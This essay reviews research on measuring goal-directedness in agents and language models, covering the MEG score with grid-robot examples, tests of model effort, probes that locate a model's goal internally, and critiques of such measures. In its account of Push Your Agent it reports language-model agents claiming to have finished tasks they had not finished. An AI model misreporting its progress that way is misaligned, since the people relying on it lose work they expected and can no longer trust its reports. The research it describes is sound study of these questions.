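Suppose a robot on the grid makes one move in each of many trials. It goes east 70 per cent of the time, north 20 per cent, and south and west 5 per cent each. The hypothesis that it wants to be in the cell to the east gives east a utility of 1 and the other moves a utility of 0.

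A perfect robot with this goal would always go east, but a clumsy one might have the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision, this behaviour gives the action d the probability

π(d) = exp(β·u(d)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′))

where u is the expected utility of an action, and the sum runs over all the actions available. The number β measures how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0 the robot moves at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best:

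MEG = max over β of the average of [ log₂ π(d) − log₂(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. For a system that makes many decisions, the value is the total over all of them.

For the robot, β = 1 predicts that it will go east 48 per cent of the time and scores 0.49 bits. β = 3 predicts 87 per cent and scores 0.50. The best value is about 1.95, which predicts 70 per cent for east and 10 per cent for each other direction. The score is then

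0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.64 bits

At the best β, the imaginary robot succeeds exactly as often as the real one. For longer tasks, the algorithm searches for this value step by step, raising β when the imaginary agent does worse than the real one and lowering β when it does better.

The same robot gets different scores for different suggested goals.

| Suggested goal | Best prediction for east, north, south, west | Score |
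|---|---|---|
| Reach the cell to the east | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 bits |
| Go north or east, either equally good | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% | 0.53 bits |
| Reach the cell to the west | 32%, 32%, 32%, 5% | 0.21 bits |
| Whichever utilities for the four cells fit best | 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.74 bits |

A robot that always went east would score 2 bits on the first goal, the maximum for four actions, and one that moved at random would score zero on every goal. The third row is above zero because the robot avoids the western cell more often than it would by chance. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so reliable avoidance also counts as evidence of a goal.

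In the last row, the utility function is unknown, so the measure searches for the one that best fits the robot's behaviour. It finds a perfect fit, as it would for any behaviour, because each cell corresponds to exactly one action. This is the old problem that any system can be described as maximising something. MacDermott and colleagues deal with it by defining utility over results in the world, excluding the system's own actions. They warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

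They also proved that multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. Another theorem applies when a system's decisions can affect a distant target only through some set of variables in between. If any utility function is allowed, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An agent that steers next week's world must therefore also appear to steer tomorrow's, so an observer needn't wait until next week to find evidence of a goal. This is a formal version of Shimi's point that one can turn a distant goal into a nearby one.

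### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff that runs along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They made the agent choose at random for between 10 and 90 per cent of its moves. The more random it was, the lower it scored, both for the true goal and for the best goal that a small neural network could find.

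In a second experiment, the agent always played perfectly and the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, since an easier task provides less evidence that the agent is trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal containing only the squares it headed for therefore predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

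The experiments were small, and the method may take too much computation for large systems. It also requires being able to run other behaviours in the same environment, so recordings of the system alone aren't enough. Two systems that behave almost identically can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, because the observer may have left out the variable that the goal concerns.

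Incompetence also still makes it hard to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. "The wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts this better than "the wasp wants sugar". By the same reasoning, a chess player who usually loses appears to be trying to lose. The post suggests including the agent's limitations in the explanation, such as how far ahead it can search, what it knows and what it wrongly believes.

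For example, suppose an animal can't tell sweet berries, worth 2 points to it, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, the animal should avoid them all. An observer who can see the difference might conclude that the animal doesn't like sweet berries. The observer can explain its behavior better by assuming that its model of the world doesn't distinguish the two kinds. But each added limitation makes the explanation longer, and with enough of them almost any goal would fit the behavior.

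### Language models that don't do their best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability by measuring ability first. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it does badly.

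In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure any of them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues also gave each model a separate task of finding the height of just one block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully.

Suppose two blocks chosen at random from four make a tower that averages 15 centimetres, and the two tallest make one of 17. Given its measuring errors, a model could average at most 16.8, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

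The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted the model with Wikipedia passages. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model, not just the task.

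All eight models are now several generations old, so their scores matter less than the method. The method assumes that the model understands how the small tasks fit together, and that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. It also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model trained to finish quickly may stop measuring because it is pursuing speed instead. Retargeting the search requires finding goals that nobody knows about, and this method can't do that.

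In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more directly. They asked language-model agents for a certain number of distinct, valid items and used a separate program to count how many each agent delivered. Agents submitted duplicates, lost track of their progress or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In one set of tasks, ordinary agents completed none, while agents with a controller that kept a list of the remaining work completed 25 to 50 per cent. Part of the persistence is in the controller, so whether such a system persists in its goal depends on whether the controller is counted as part of it.

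### Looking for the goal inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour and internal signals together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

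The model chose worse moves on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its bad moves were towards the key. They suspected the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

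They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal signals. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. They placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had finished reasoning, the map was harder to recover, but a probe could predict the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent before the reasoning.

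The reconstructed maps could help show whether the model's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs or from the lack of a goal. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for where it thought the goal was. But some wrong moves would be right by chance on any slightly different map. The real map also explained the model's moves better overall, since about 87 per cent were optimal on it, compared with 82 per cent on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues think that forcing the probe to name a single goal square discards the model's uncertainty about where the goal is.

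The most important result for Wentworth's proposal came from a preliminary experiment in which Arghal and colleagues tried to change what the model was aiming for. They replaced some of its internal signals with signals from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had decoded the map, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the signals were replaced in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. The first of these is close to giving the model a different grid.

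Researchers could read the approximate goal in one place but couldn't change it there. This is weak evidence against retargeting, since the experiment was simple and the model small, but it shows that finding a goal with a probe isn't enough to locate the setting that controls it. The task was also easier than Wentworth's, because the goal was written in the prompt and the researchers knew what to look for.

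### Is the goal only in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods measures a property of the system. Their argument, which also applies to the later work by Cai and Arghal, begins with behaviour. To calculate MEG, someone has to decide what the possible actions and results are and which utility functions to consider, and the score depends on those choices.

In one of their deliberately strange examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Every path is optimal, so random movement looks the same as pursuit. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero if the model treats all the outcomes as the same. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that the score depends on how one writes the model, and that a zero shows only that all behaviours score equally.

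A more serious example has two mice and one piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, including what it believes about the other's beliefs. MEG covers a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. Game-theory methods can handle the two mice, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

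To support their claim that looking inside a system doesn't help, they also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another classifier to work out from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals aren't directly encoded in networks. This experiment is weak support for such a broad claim, as they partly concede, because a different classifier might have succeeded. The small networks also didn't plan or search, so it isn't clear that they had goals in the sense that matters here. Arghal and colleagues did better by reading the signals of one network while it was working.

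Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if the assumptions are stated. They would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

They are right that the scores depend on the observer's model. In the table above, the same robot scored anywhere from 0.21 to 0.74 bits, and nothing about the robot makes one of these scores the correct one. But a description can depend on a model and still be a natural abstraction. A natural latent also depends on the observer's probabilities and choice of parts, and even temperature wouldn't qualify if a natural abstraction had to be independent of every choice the observer makes. Observers who make different reasonable choices must still arrive at about the same summary.

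Different observers of the grid robot would probably agree on its target, even though they would calculate different scores. One might record every move, another only the robot's position once a minute, and a third only where each trip ends. *Goal-directedness* recommends this kind of check. It treats the observer's model of the world as part of the explanation, so one can change the model and see whether the conclusion changes.

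The two mice are a harder case, because two observers may infer opposite goals if only one of them allows for bluffing. If such disagreements are common, goals in groups of agents aren't natural abstractions, even if the goal of a robot alone on a grid is one.

### Testing whether a goal is a natural latent

None of these researchers checked whether a system's goal meets the two conditions for a natural latent, redundancy and mediation. A test could compare two separate stretches of the system's behaviour. The goal would meet the redundancy condition if an observer could infer the same goal from either stretch alone. It would meet the mediation condition if, once the observer knew the goal, the first stretch no longer helped to predict the second.

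The conditions are about probabilities, so the test needs many systems with different goals. If there is only one system with a known goal, that goal is a constant, and a constant is always redundant. The goals should also come from training, because if the experimenter writes the same goal into both prompts, finding it in both stretches proves nothing about the system.

Suppose half the mice in a colony prefer cheese and half prefer nuts. The cheese is always on the left and the nuts are always on the right, and each mouse goes to its favourite nine times in ten. Twenty choices by one mouse are then mathematically identical to twenty tosses of a coin from the bag, so the mouse's favourite food, like the kind of coin, is very nearly a natural latent over the two halves of those choices. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore have a goal that passes the test, if we observe enough of its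 behaviour.

But a biased coin, which has no goal, passes the same test. The mice might just have a habit of turning left or right. To tell a habit from a goal, the experimenter has to swap the food between the two stretches, so that the same goal requires the opposite turn. The natural latent conditions only test whether a description is a good summary, so they can't show that it describes a goal.

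Mediation will probably be the harder condition to meet. Suppose each robot on a grid has one of 256 targets, and half the robots travel east or west first while the other half travel north or south first. Each robot makes two trips from different starting cells. Except for the few trips that run in a straight line, either trip reveals both the target and the habit, so the trips share about 8 + 1 = 9 bits. Given the target alone, the trips still share the habit, so the mediation error is about 1 bit. The natural latent over the robots' moves is the target together with the habit.

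If we record only where each trip ends, the habit disappears from the data and the target is an exact natural latent. This fits Wentworth's idea that a goal concerns something far away, since the route affects nothing beyond the end of the trip. Whether a goal is natural may therefore depend on whether we take the parts to be a system's actions or their distant results.

Stretches of a real language model's behavior share more than a habit of this kind. The model that Arghal and colleagues studied was drawn to useless keys, and Everitt and colleagues found that some models are consistently more diligent than others. An observer who knew only the goal would miss both. Both could be added to the latent, but a summary that includes every quirk of a network is not much simpler than the network. It would be useful to find that a goal and a few numbers for competence explain nearly all the information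 that the stretches share.

A further test could treat a network's internal signals and its later behaviour as the two parts, and check whether researchers can infer the same goal from each. If they can, they would know that a probe was reading something that also governs what the system does elsewhere. They would still have to change the goal and see whether the behaviour changed too, because a natural latent can be easy to read from many places and hard to alter from any one of them. For example, someone can measure a gear's speed from any patch of its metal, but can't change that speed by altering the motion of a single patch.
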